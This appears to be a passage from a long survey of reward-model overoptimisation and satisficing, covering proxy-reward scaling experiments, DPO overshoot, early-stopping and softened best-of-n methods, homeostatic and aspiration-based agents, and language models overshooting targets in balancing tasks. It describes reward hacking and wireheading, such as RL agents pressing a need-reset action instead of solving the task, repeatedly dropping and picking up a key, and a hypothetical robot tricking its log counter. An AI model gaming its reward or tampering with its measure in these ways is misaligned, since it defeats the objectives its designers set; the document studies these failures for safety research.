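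More preference data also helped, though α and β followed no clean trend. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training on 8000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-weight policy with a 6-billion-weight one and found that the larger policy did not overshoot sooner. It gave better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately.

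Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for measuring pressure within one method but poor for comparing methods. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

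Their curve also suggests an alternative to stopping, which is to collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy along the way. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it.

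Independent bell-curve error alone can't explain the fall after the peak, because it limits the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to extremal failure, in which selection reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

The hump is evidence about the selection process the researchers applied, and it doesn't show whether the language model is a satisficer or an optimiser. In best-of-n, the researchers choose n and the model only supplies answers, so any two models with the same distribution of answers will produce the same curve. Reinforcement learning changes the model, but the researchers decided how long to train it, and they measured its scores without testing whether it would pass up a higher score once it had a good one.

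The gold model may also make proxies look safer than they are. It shared an architecture with the proxies, so they may have shared some of its mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake does not lower the gold score. The experiment also leaves out the gap between the labels real raters give and what they want.

### Overshoot without a separate reward model

Some newer methods don't use a reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is based on the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. At that optimum, an answer's reward determines how much more likely training makes it, so DPO can use the change in the answer's probability as its reward. Developers can then train the language model directly on the raters' choices by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

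These methods overshoot even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of penalty, and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries written by people. As the KL divergence grew, the models won more of these comparisons at first, then fewer. With weak penalties, most runs did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model overshot almost immediately, while the largest hardly overshot at all with IPO.

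The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't show which formula describes the pattern.

Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the fact that preference data doesn't fully determine how likely a model should make each answer. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. The training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A model can achieve this by giving A and B 50 per cent each, or by giving them 0.1 per cent each and C the remaining 99.8 per cent. Training can therefore move a model towards unrated answers without increasing the loss.

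The peak is hard to find from the training figures because, for a model of a given size, neither its loss nor its accuracy at predicting preferences had much relation to its win rate. Developers would need an outside judge to know when to stop. Correcting for longer answers, a known weakness of DPO, did not remove the peak.

### How much pressure the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues showed that more data helps but found no simple law for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It follows from their two limits on the gain in true reward, one set by the KL divergence K and the other by the number of comparisons M:

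gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

A limit on the gain might be too high to be useful, so they also proved that a policy can come close to it. With M comparisons, developers can rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For a new question, the policy picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the question. When M and K are large, this policy achieves at least about 70 per cent of the limit, even if the raters' choices are noisy.

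The law implies that the optimisation pressure, K, should grow like log(pM), where p is again the chance that a given answer suits a new question. Less pressure would waste some of the information in the preference data. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data supports ten times as many draws, which raises K by 2.3 nats.

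Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model came from the Llama family and the proxies from Qwen, which makes shared mistakes less likely than in the 2022 experiment. They took 1000 questions that real users had put to chatbots, generated 600 answers to each and arranged each question's answers in 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8192 answers to each of 128 new questions, applied best-of-n with every proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n.

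For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 per cent for a line in √M and 57 per cent for one in M. The result also held for the larger proxies, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the answers that imitates the KL-penalised optimum. It held with noisy labels too, though the fit was slightly worse when noise changed about a third of them.

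The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. A line in log M fit almost as well as a line in √log M for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two forms were statistically distinguishable only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. With either form, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion.

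These fits also concern the height of the peak, whereas the practical rule concerns where the peak falls. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold scores, which developers wouldn't have. Developers can't calculate the peak's location from the rule either, because nobody knows p for a real set of questions. They can use the rule to work out how the pressure should grow with the data, but they still have to find a starting point by measurement.

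The newer results replace the earlier pair of fitted numbers for each proxy with a single relation between preference data and the best achievable gain. They also show no sign of a threshold at 2000 comparisons, since one smooth curve fits from 600 upwards. The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not how far the true value falls after the peak, because the theory's limits level off and never come down. The size of that fall still depends on the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with trained policies to later work.

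### Stopping when the proxy's gains slow down

If developers have some idea of how wrong the proxy might be, they can decide when to stop optimising it without measuring the true value. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out a rule for this in small simulated worlds in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and a policy receives more reward the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to slide along it, which still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward.

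Suppose the true reward lies at most θ degrees from the proxy, and the next step of training points φ degrees away from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is φ + θ degrees from the step. The step then lowers the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ

The left-hand side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the gain from a step straight towards the proxy. With θ = 30 degrees, training should therefore stop once a step gains less than half of that maximum. In an idealised form of training, the gain per unit of distance only falls, so no later step would be safe either.

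Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies of varying quality in grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to a few hundred situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward, so the 19.3 per cent figure is little guide to how often this happens in practice.

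Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Most proxies in the experiment would never have caused a fall in true reward, and for those, stopping early could only reduce it. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee also fails if the true reward lies further from the proxy than θ, and the policy may then overshoot as badly as it would without early stopping.

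Like satisficing, the rule ends a search before the maximum. But it stops when the proxy is improving too slowly, whereas Simon's satisficer stops when an option is good enough. Training therefore continues while the proxy is rising quickly, even if the policy already scores very well.

### Softening the choice

Another remedy, softened best-of-n, still draws n answers but doesn't always pick the one with the highest proxy score. It picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's proxy score. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 makes every answer equally likely to be picked, which is the same as drawing only one.

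Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that softening helps most when the proxy is poor. Their measure of the proxy's error helps to explain why:

(1/λ) log E[e^(λ × error²)]

Here E is the average over the base policy's answers. When λ is close to zero, this is the mean squared error, and as λ grows it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. If a proxy is wrong by 0.1 on 999 answers in 1000 and by 3 on the remaining one, the measure is 0.02 when λ is close to zero, 2.2 when λ is 1, and 7.6 when λ is 5. The harder the selection, the more its outcome depends on the proxy's worst mistakes rather than its usual accuracy.

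Softening works poorly on raw scores if an exploit scores far above everything else, because the exponential magnifies the gap. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) replaced each score with its percentile rank, from 0 to 1. In the example where one option in 1000 is an exploit, best-of-1000 picks an exploit 63 per cent of the time. Softening with λ = 20 on ranks reduces this to about 2 per cent and raises the expected true value from −31 to about 0.3.

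Best-of-20 does equally well in that example, so softening is only a finer way to reduce the pressure. Like other ways of reducing it, softening would sacrifice true value if there were no exploits. The softened choice would then have an expected true value of about 1.3, against 2.3 for best-of-1000.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduced best-of-Poisson, which samples a random number of answers (one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ) and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are percentile ranks, the result almost matches the KL-penalised optimum, with at most about 0.007 nats more KL divergence for the same average proxy score. Developers can therefore imitate different strengths of RLHF by changing μ, without retraining the model. Best-of-Poisson is still an optimiser, because it has no score at which an answer counts as good enough.

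### Choosing how far to go

Each of these methods has a setting that developers must choose. Khalaf and colleagues call this choice "hedging". Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It searches for the setting at which slightly more pressure would neither raise nor lower the average true score.

In their toy example, the proxy score x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true value is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that the best answer is worth 1. That answer is at about the 92nd percentile of proxy scores, and the top-scoring answers are nearly worthless. A single random draw is worth 0.19 on average. With best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n draws, the average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13 and falls to 0.27 when n is 100.

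A satisficer can do better than any of these. If it takes the first answer above the 85th percentile, it needs about seven draws and averages 0.80, because it doesn't favour the worthless answers at the top over the good ones just below. But it is just as sensitive to its threshold. At the 99th percentile it averages 0.16, less than a random draw.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true value has at most one turning point as the pressure rises. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it is false in that general form. Suppose answers are good in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, bad from there to the 99th percentile, good again up to the 99.999th, and bad above that. Best-of-n then has a 51 per cent chance of picking a good answer with one draw, 18 per cent with 20, 99 per cent with 1000, and almost zero with a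 million. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Without such a condition, a procedure that looks for a single turning point may settle on the wrong one.

Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy they had reversed for the highest-scoring answers. When they reversed only the top 5 per cent, softened best-of-n with the right λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 per cent from around 50 draws onwards.

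They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. Overshoot was more pronounced when the proxies had less data or noisier labels. A few proxies made the answers worse from the start, so it was best to ignore them and draw only once. With others, the true score fell or stayed flat at first and rose only after many draws. The researchers called this "reward grokking" and did not explain it. Where overshoot did occur, the softened method stayed almost level after its peak as the number of draws increased. Its peak was the same as that of best-of-n, so softening would not have helped a developer who had already found the right n.

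## Reinforcement learners given rewards that can be satisfied

The reward models in these experiments put no ceiling on an answer's score, so there was always a higher score to train towards. A designer might instead give a reinforcement learner a reward that stops increasing once the agent has enough. In theory, training on such a reward should produce something like the capped paperclip maximiser rather than a satisficer. In small simulated worlds, trained agents have often fallen well short of that ideal.

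### Food that an agent can have too much of

Animals keep quantities such as blood sugar within a healthy range, which biologists call homeostasis. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents simulated worlds in which an agent has needs of this kind. It argues that goals with an upper limit lower the stakes of optimising, which weakens the incentive for extreme actions and reduces Goodhart failure.

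Each world is a five-by-five grid. In the simplest, the agent earns points for every bite of food, without limit. In the homeostatic version, the agent can sense how much food is in its body, and it loses points whenever the amount falls below one threshold or rises above another. Another world adds a separate need for drink, and food can't make up for a lack of it. Another adds gold and silver coins, which the agent can collect without limit but with diminishing returns for each kind. If n coins of one kind were worth √n points, for example, 50 gold and 50 silver coins would be worth about 14 points, but 100 gold coins would be worth only 10.

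Pihlakas and Pyykkö trained agents for about a million steps with each of three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) and tested them on new layouts. The table compares their average scores with those of an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The ranges cover three network designs.

| World | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
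| Unlimited food | 1 | 20 | 4 to 9 | about 1 | 20 |
| Food, with penalties for too little or too much | −91 | −91 to −92 | −92 | −92 | 8 |
| Food and drink, with the same penalties | −182 | −182 to −184 | −184 to −185 | −185 | 16 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176 | −173 to −183 | −183 | −183 | 17 |

DQN matched the hand-written rules when food was unlimited, but did no better than random movement when the agent also had to stop eating. Testing the agents on the layout they had trained on helped only a little, and the best DQN agent still scored −73.

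An agent that ate as much as it could would fail the homeostatic test, but so would one that had learned nothing, as the random agent's score shows. The published totals don't distinguish overeating from starvation. The results are therefore good evidence that these algorithms don't easily learn to stay within a target range, but not that the trained agents were maximising food.

### An action that resets the needs

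A ceiling on reward might also discourage cheating, since no exploit can earn more than the ceiling. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this by giving agents an easy way to satisfy their needs without doing their task. AI researchers call it wireheading when an agent tampers with its own reward signal in this way.

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640. In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent fetches a ball from behind a locked door. The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1, and the matching event reduces it. The agent's overall drive is the sum of the squared needs:

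D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At every step, the agent receives the fall in D as a reward, or loses the rise. These rewards cannot add up to more than 0.75 in an episode:

1. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D_T the drive at the end, the total is (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T).
2. All the terms in between cancel, which leaves D₀ − D_T.
3. D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and D_T is a sum of squares and so never negative. The total is therefore at most 0.75.

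The same limit holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. It also holds if the agent can set its needs to zero, because zero is another value of D.

Metoyer used PPO to train agents with and without an action that resets all three needs to zero. In the table, a run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training. "Rescaling" means dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, much as GRPO does.

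| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

On DoorKey, agents with the reset action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes and wandered until time was nearly up.

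### Whether the reward asked for this

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. An agent that resets its needs once and then takes 17 steps to the goal, the median length of the shortest route in DoorKey, earns about 0.97 for the task. Its needs have hardly grown by then, so it also keeps at least 0.71 from the reward for relief, for a total of nearly 1.7. The reward therefore favours pressing the reset once or twice and then solving the task.

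Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. With the reset available, the best solving route found was worth at least 1.46 on every layout, even with later rewards discounted. The only close case was DoorKey without the reset, at a growth rate of 1/20, where the shortest route was worth 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. On those 35, the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again along the way to earn more than the cap.

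These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the real agents saw only the nearby squares. The limited view probably doesn't explain the failure, because agents without the reset had the same view, and at the slower growth rate they learned to reach the goal in about 20 steps.

When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 DoorKey layouts, those with the reset collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible reward for relief, but their total reward was less than half that of the best routes that solved the layouts. On these results alone, the agents might seem to be satisficers that did not look for the goal because their needs were already low.

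The DoorKey agents with the reset don't fit that description, because they had hardly settled on any behaviour. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With seven actions, it is highest when all seven are equally likely, at ln 7, or about 1.95. These agents' median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in all four settings, so they were choosing almost at random. They had adjusted only how often they pressed the reset, which was 6–10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and 19–27 per cent when needs grew fast.

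Metoyer concluded that the learner had failed at a task the objective still rewarded. The proposed explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that an agent picking its actions at random presses the reset about once in seven steps, or 91 times in a full episode. This keeps its needs low and probably earns it most of the 0.75 without any skill. The reward for reaching the goal is rare at this stage, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure it.

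The training records fit this account. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. In 77 of those runs it later failed. Most of these agents had found the goal by chance without learning to return, and only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it.

An agent can ignore a better option without having a rule for when to stop. To identify a satisficer, researchers would also need evidence that the agent could get the better result, or at least keep searching for it.

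### Charging for the reset

The reward for relief helped until agents could trigger it themselves. On DoorKey with rescaling, agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the reward for relief at the slower growth rate raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well reduced it to 1. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, since agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly.

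Metoyer then penalised the agent for each press. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of runs in which the agent solved the task only from 1 to 3 of 20, but with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, it solved the task in all 20. In a smaller grid simple enough to calculate exactly, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011.

Metoyer called the penalty of 0.1 modest, which it is for an agent that presses once. But an agent that acts at random for a full episode would lose about 9 points, and the task's maximum reward is only 1. The penalty may have worked mainly by discouraging random behaviour, so a system that uses an exploit rarely but with great effect might not respond in the same way.

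Some agents without the reset found another trick, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. With rescaling, none of 20 DoorKey runs ended this way when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The trick reduced the agents' overall reward because the other two needs kept growing. It didn't persist in KeyCorridor, or in DoorKey without rescaling.

The result was very different when Metoyer gave some agents a reward without a ceiling, a fixed bonus for each pick-up with rescaling off. All 20 runs exploited the bonus, as their reward favoured, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points per episode. The ceiling removed the incentive to abandon the task, as Pihlakas and Pyykkö would expect, but it didn't ensure that training would find the better policy.

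Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of training, and the results did not support 9 of the 23. These 9 included the predictions that agents would keep pressing at a charge of 0.1 and solve only about 3 of 20 runs, that growing needs would speed up learning, and that repeated pick-ups would persist in KeyCorridor. The results in both tasks supported the prediction that the reset would displace the task, but Metoyer made the comparison with the cap on real layouts only after the experiments.

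The work is a single preprint that tests one learning algorithm, PPO, on two small grid tasks. Metoyer didn't vary PPO's entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour. That setting could matter a great deal, because the failed agents kept acting almost at random.

### A learner with an aspiration level

In those experiments, the limit was in the reward and the learner was an ordinary one. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a learner with an aspiration level of its own. It chooses repeatedly among a few actions, each of which pays 1 with some unknown probability and otherwise 0. Their rule, risk-sensitive satisficing, gives each action the value

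I = ρ × (r̄ − S)

where ρ is the action's share of past trials, r̄ is its average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the agent has tried action A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B 20 times, with an average of 0.4.

| Aspiration level | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.08 | 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.06 | B |
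| 0.5 | 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.08 | 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.02 | A |

With an aspiration level of 0.7, neither action is good enough. The agent tries B, even though B has done worse, because B's shortfall is multiplied by its small share of the trials. With a level of 0.5, A is good enough and the agent repeats it. It would do so even if B had a higher average of 0.8, because B's value would be 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, still below A's.

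The same formula determines whether the agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Suppose a third action, C, always gives a reward of 1 because of such a flaw, and the agent has never tried it. C's share of the trials is zero, so its value is zero. With an aspiration level of 0.5, A has a higher value, 0.08, and the agent never discovers the flaw as long as A's average stays above 0.5. With a level of 0.7, A and B both have negative values, so the agent tries C at once. C then has a value of about 0.003, the only positive one, and the agent keeps choosing it. This agrees with the earlier prediction that an unmet target drives a satisficer towards exploits, though Shinriki and colleagues' simulations contained no such flaw.

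An aspiration level that no action can meet keeps the agent exploring forever. If only A and B are available, their averages stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the level is 0.7, the agent's choices keep evening out the two actions' values. The values are equal when A has three quarters of the trials and B has one quarter, because each action's share of the trials multiplied by its shortfall from the level is then the same (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3). The agent therefore keeps choosing B a quarter of the time and receives, on average, 0.05 less reward per trial than if it always chose A.

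Shinriki and colleagues compared the rule with other methods in 1000 simulations, each with eight actions whose chances of giving a reward were random. They measured regret, the total reward an agent can expect to lose by not always choosing the best action. The main alternative to the rule was SAT-UCB⁺, which picks among the actions that meet the aspiration level and uses a standard exploration method when none does.

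In the first test, the aspiration level was halfway between the best action's probability of reward and the second-best's. Risk-sensitive satisficing and its randomised version, Softsatisficing, both had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺. But designers could set this level only if they already knew what the agent was supposed to find out. Only the best action meets it, so satisficing at that level amounts to optimising.

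In the second test, they set the aspiration level at 1, which was out of reach. The regret of the plain rule and of Softsatisficing grew linearly, as in the example with A and B. A version that lowers its aspiration level as evidence comes in, much as Simon's seller lowers his price, again had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺. These results show that a satisficing learner can find good actions efficiently, and that an unrealistic target can lead to high regret unless the agent revises it.

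At each step, an agent following the rule calculates a value for every action and takes the one with the highest value. This is a small optimisation, but the agent's behaviour satisfices because of what the value measures. An observer who found this calculation inside a trained network might well mistake the network for a reward optimiser.

### Passing a target from step to step

An aspiration level is a minimum, so an agent can go far beyond it. Researchers in the SatisfIA project design "aspiration-based" agents that aim to land on a target or within a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that does this over a sequence of decisions. With a single measure and a single target value, the algorithm works as follows.

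1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task and calculates, for each situation and each action, the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
2. It gives each action it considers a target. This is the agent's current target if the action can reach it, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can reach.
3. If the chosen action's target is too low or too high, the agent picks at random between that action and one that errs in the other direction. It sets the probabilities so that the two targets average out to the current one.
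4. After acting, the agent sees which situation it is in. It sets its new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals now possible as the action's target had between the action's lowest and highest.

Suppose a robot has to bring home five logs on average, and can go to a forest. Half the time it will find a fallen tree there and can take from 4 to 12 logs, and otherwise it can take from 0 to 4. The lowest expected total for the forest is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and the highest is ½ × 12 + ½ × 4 = 8. Five is halfway between them, so the robot goes to the forest and takes the number of logs halfway between the least and the most it can take there. This is 8 logs if there is a tree and 2 if there isn't, which averages five.

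The rescaling in step 4 works because the lowest totals in the possible situations average out to the action's lowest total, and the highest totals average out to its highest. If the agent aims for the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals in each situation, the results average out to the action's target. Dima and colleagues applied this argument at every step to prove that the guarantee holds for the whole task.

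If the forest is closed, the robot can get at most 4 logs from a shed or exactly 7 from a sawmill. It goes to the shed with probability ⅔ and to the sawmill with probability ⅓, which gives the right average (⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 7 = 5) even though it never brings home 5 logs on any single trip.

This matters when the measure is flawed. Suppose the robot can trick the log counter into reading 100. If it does so 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stays at home, the expected reading is five, and the robot has met its target without fetching any wood. A robot with a target has less reason to use the exploit than a maximiser, which would use it every time, but it may still use it.

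Many policies can usually meet a given target, and Dima and colleagues proposed choosing among them to make the agent safer. The agent could favour actions that keep the total predictable, which would discourage it from tricking the counter, or actions close to a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid situations where it would be able to throw the world into disorder. Because these criteria may also be flawed, they advised against optimising them and suggested choosing actions at random, with safer-looking ones more likely. They gave formulas for several of the criteria but no evidence that agents using them do less harm.

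The full algorithm handles several measures at once. A shopper's target might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The designers can also set a target range instead of a single value. If the range runs from a minimum to the highest possible total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the range may shrink during the task and exclude the highest totals, so the agent can end up avoiding maximisation more often than a satisficer would.

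The single-measure agent has to work out which policies give the highest and lowest totals to find out which targets are possible, but it normally follows neither policy. Like the risk-sensitive rule, it maximises as part of its calculation but does not behave as a maximiser.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know the probability of every outcome of every action, the world must have a finite number of situations and never return to an earlier one, and the target must be achievable. Dima and colleagues suggested that an agent that does not know these probabilities could learn the highest and lowest totals from experience, but they described their results for a single measure as preliminary. Such an agent could only be as reliable as its estimates, which would be wrong wherever it had not yet discovered an exploit.

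## Language models in tasks where more is not better

Researchers can give a language model a balancing task without further training. A prompt describes what to keep steady, and the model decides at every step how much to take. The model can therefore fail only by ignoring or misunderstanding a limit stated in the prompt, whereas the agents in the grid worlds had to discover their limits through reward.

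### Targets that excess harms

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2024, on four tasks of this kind. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model saw the rules, the current state, and a full record of its earlier actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

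In the simplest task, the model has to keep a single level near a target. At each step, the level rises by the amount the model consumes and changes by a random whole number from −5 to +3. The random change averages −1, so holding the level steady takes about one unit of consumption per step. Each unit consumed earns one point. If the level is more than 10 away from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of distance from the target, so it loses 110 points per step when the level is 11 above target. Both models mostly kept the level near the target.

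Both models did much worse with two independent levels, A and B. Each had runs in which it drove one level far beyond its target, often after handling both well for a while. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption for B by five units at nearly every step from the 31st onwards. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, which earned it 325 points and a penalty of 109,840 for excess. B finished 10,978 above its target of 100.

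Another task has no upper limit but rewards balance. The model divides up to ten units per step between two stocks, A and B, one starting at 110 and the other at 120. Each further unit in a stock is worth less than the one before, and a penalty grows with the gap between the stocks. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, then moved towards A, and put all ten units into A at every step from step 11. It ended with 1076 in A and 154 in B. Its harvests earned about 254 points over the run, compared with 337 for an even outcome. On the last step it earned 0.9 points for harvesting and lost 460 for imbalance.

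Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ran this task with a one-sentence hint in the prompt that balancing the two totals was beneficial. The models did better but still failed in some runs. In one of these runs, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10 in the first six steps, then put all ten into B for the remaining 94.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* doesn't report how often the models failed with or without the hint, so it is unclear how much the hint helped. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explained in the paper that averages hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect A in some runs and B in others. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. With ten attempts per model, a count would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

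The prompts also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", so the tests can't show whether a model would settle for enough without that instruction. They do show that the models sometimes went far beyond a limit when stopping at it would have earned more.

### Maximising or copying

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compared this behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, but also suggested that the models might be continuing patterns in their own recent actions. After 40 steps, the text a model has to continue consists mostly of numbers it wrote itself.

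The run that ended 10,978 above target fits the second explanation better. The prompt set no limit on consumption, so a model trying to consume as much as possible could have asked for a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini raised its requests by five units at a time. When it paused for a step to feed A, it resumed the series where it had stopped, with 85 units after 80. It also kept regulating A competently while the other level rose far above its target. In the published steps it gave A roughly what A lacked, and A stayed within 10 of its target.

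Some of the other published runs are even harder to explain as maximising:

- In one two-level run, B was more than 200 above target when GPT-4o mini's consumption for B went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. A maximiser had no reason to cut back, and a model trying to correct the excess would have gone straight to zero.
- With the hint to balance, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between splits of 5–5 and 6–4. Favouring A was right at first, because A had started behind. The stocks were level by step 12, but the model kept alternating and A finished 88 ahead.
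- In a task with a food supply that regrows up to a maximum of 20, a model can take five units every step and still find the supply full again. GPT-4o mini took two, three and four units in rotation, an average of three, while the supply stayed at 20.

In the last case the model took too little, leaving food untouched. Maximising consumption can't explain that, but a habit of continuing patterns can lead to too much or too little, depending on the pattern.

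Copying doesn't explain everything either, because the models also had a record of their own actions when they managed a single level, and they mostly kept that level steady. A version of *BioBlue* that appeared by June 2026 includes the copying hypothesis in its abstract and leaves open why the failure occurs only with several objectives. The abstract mentions no newer models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also selected the published runs to illustrate failures, so those runs can't show which pattern is most common.

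Another of their hypotheses is that training teaches models to add up different rewards, which can make it best to put everything into one objective. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards in these tasks add up to more when the model balances its objectives. The 325 points for consumption didn't make up for a loss of 109,840. The hypothesis works only if the model adds up the amounts it collects and ignores the rewards it is shown.

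### What a record of mistakes does

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that a model's own record can mislead it. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

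All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of making no mistakes in t turns is pᵗ. At 99 per cent per turn, half of attempts would go 69 turns without a mistake. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts, so its average accuracy over those turns must have been below about 95.5 per cent. Accuracy per turn also kept falling as the task went on.

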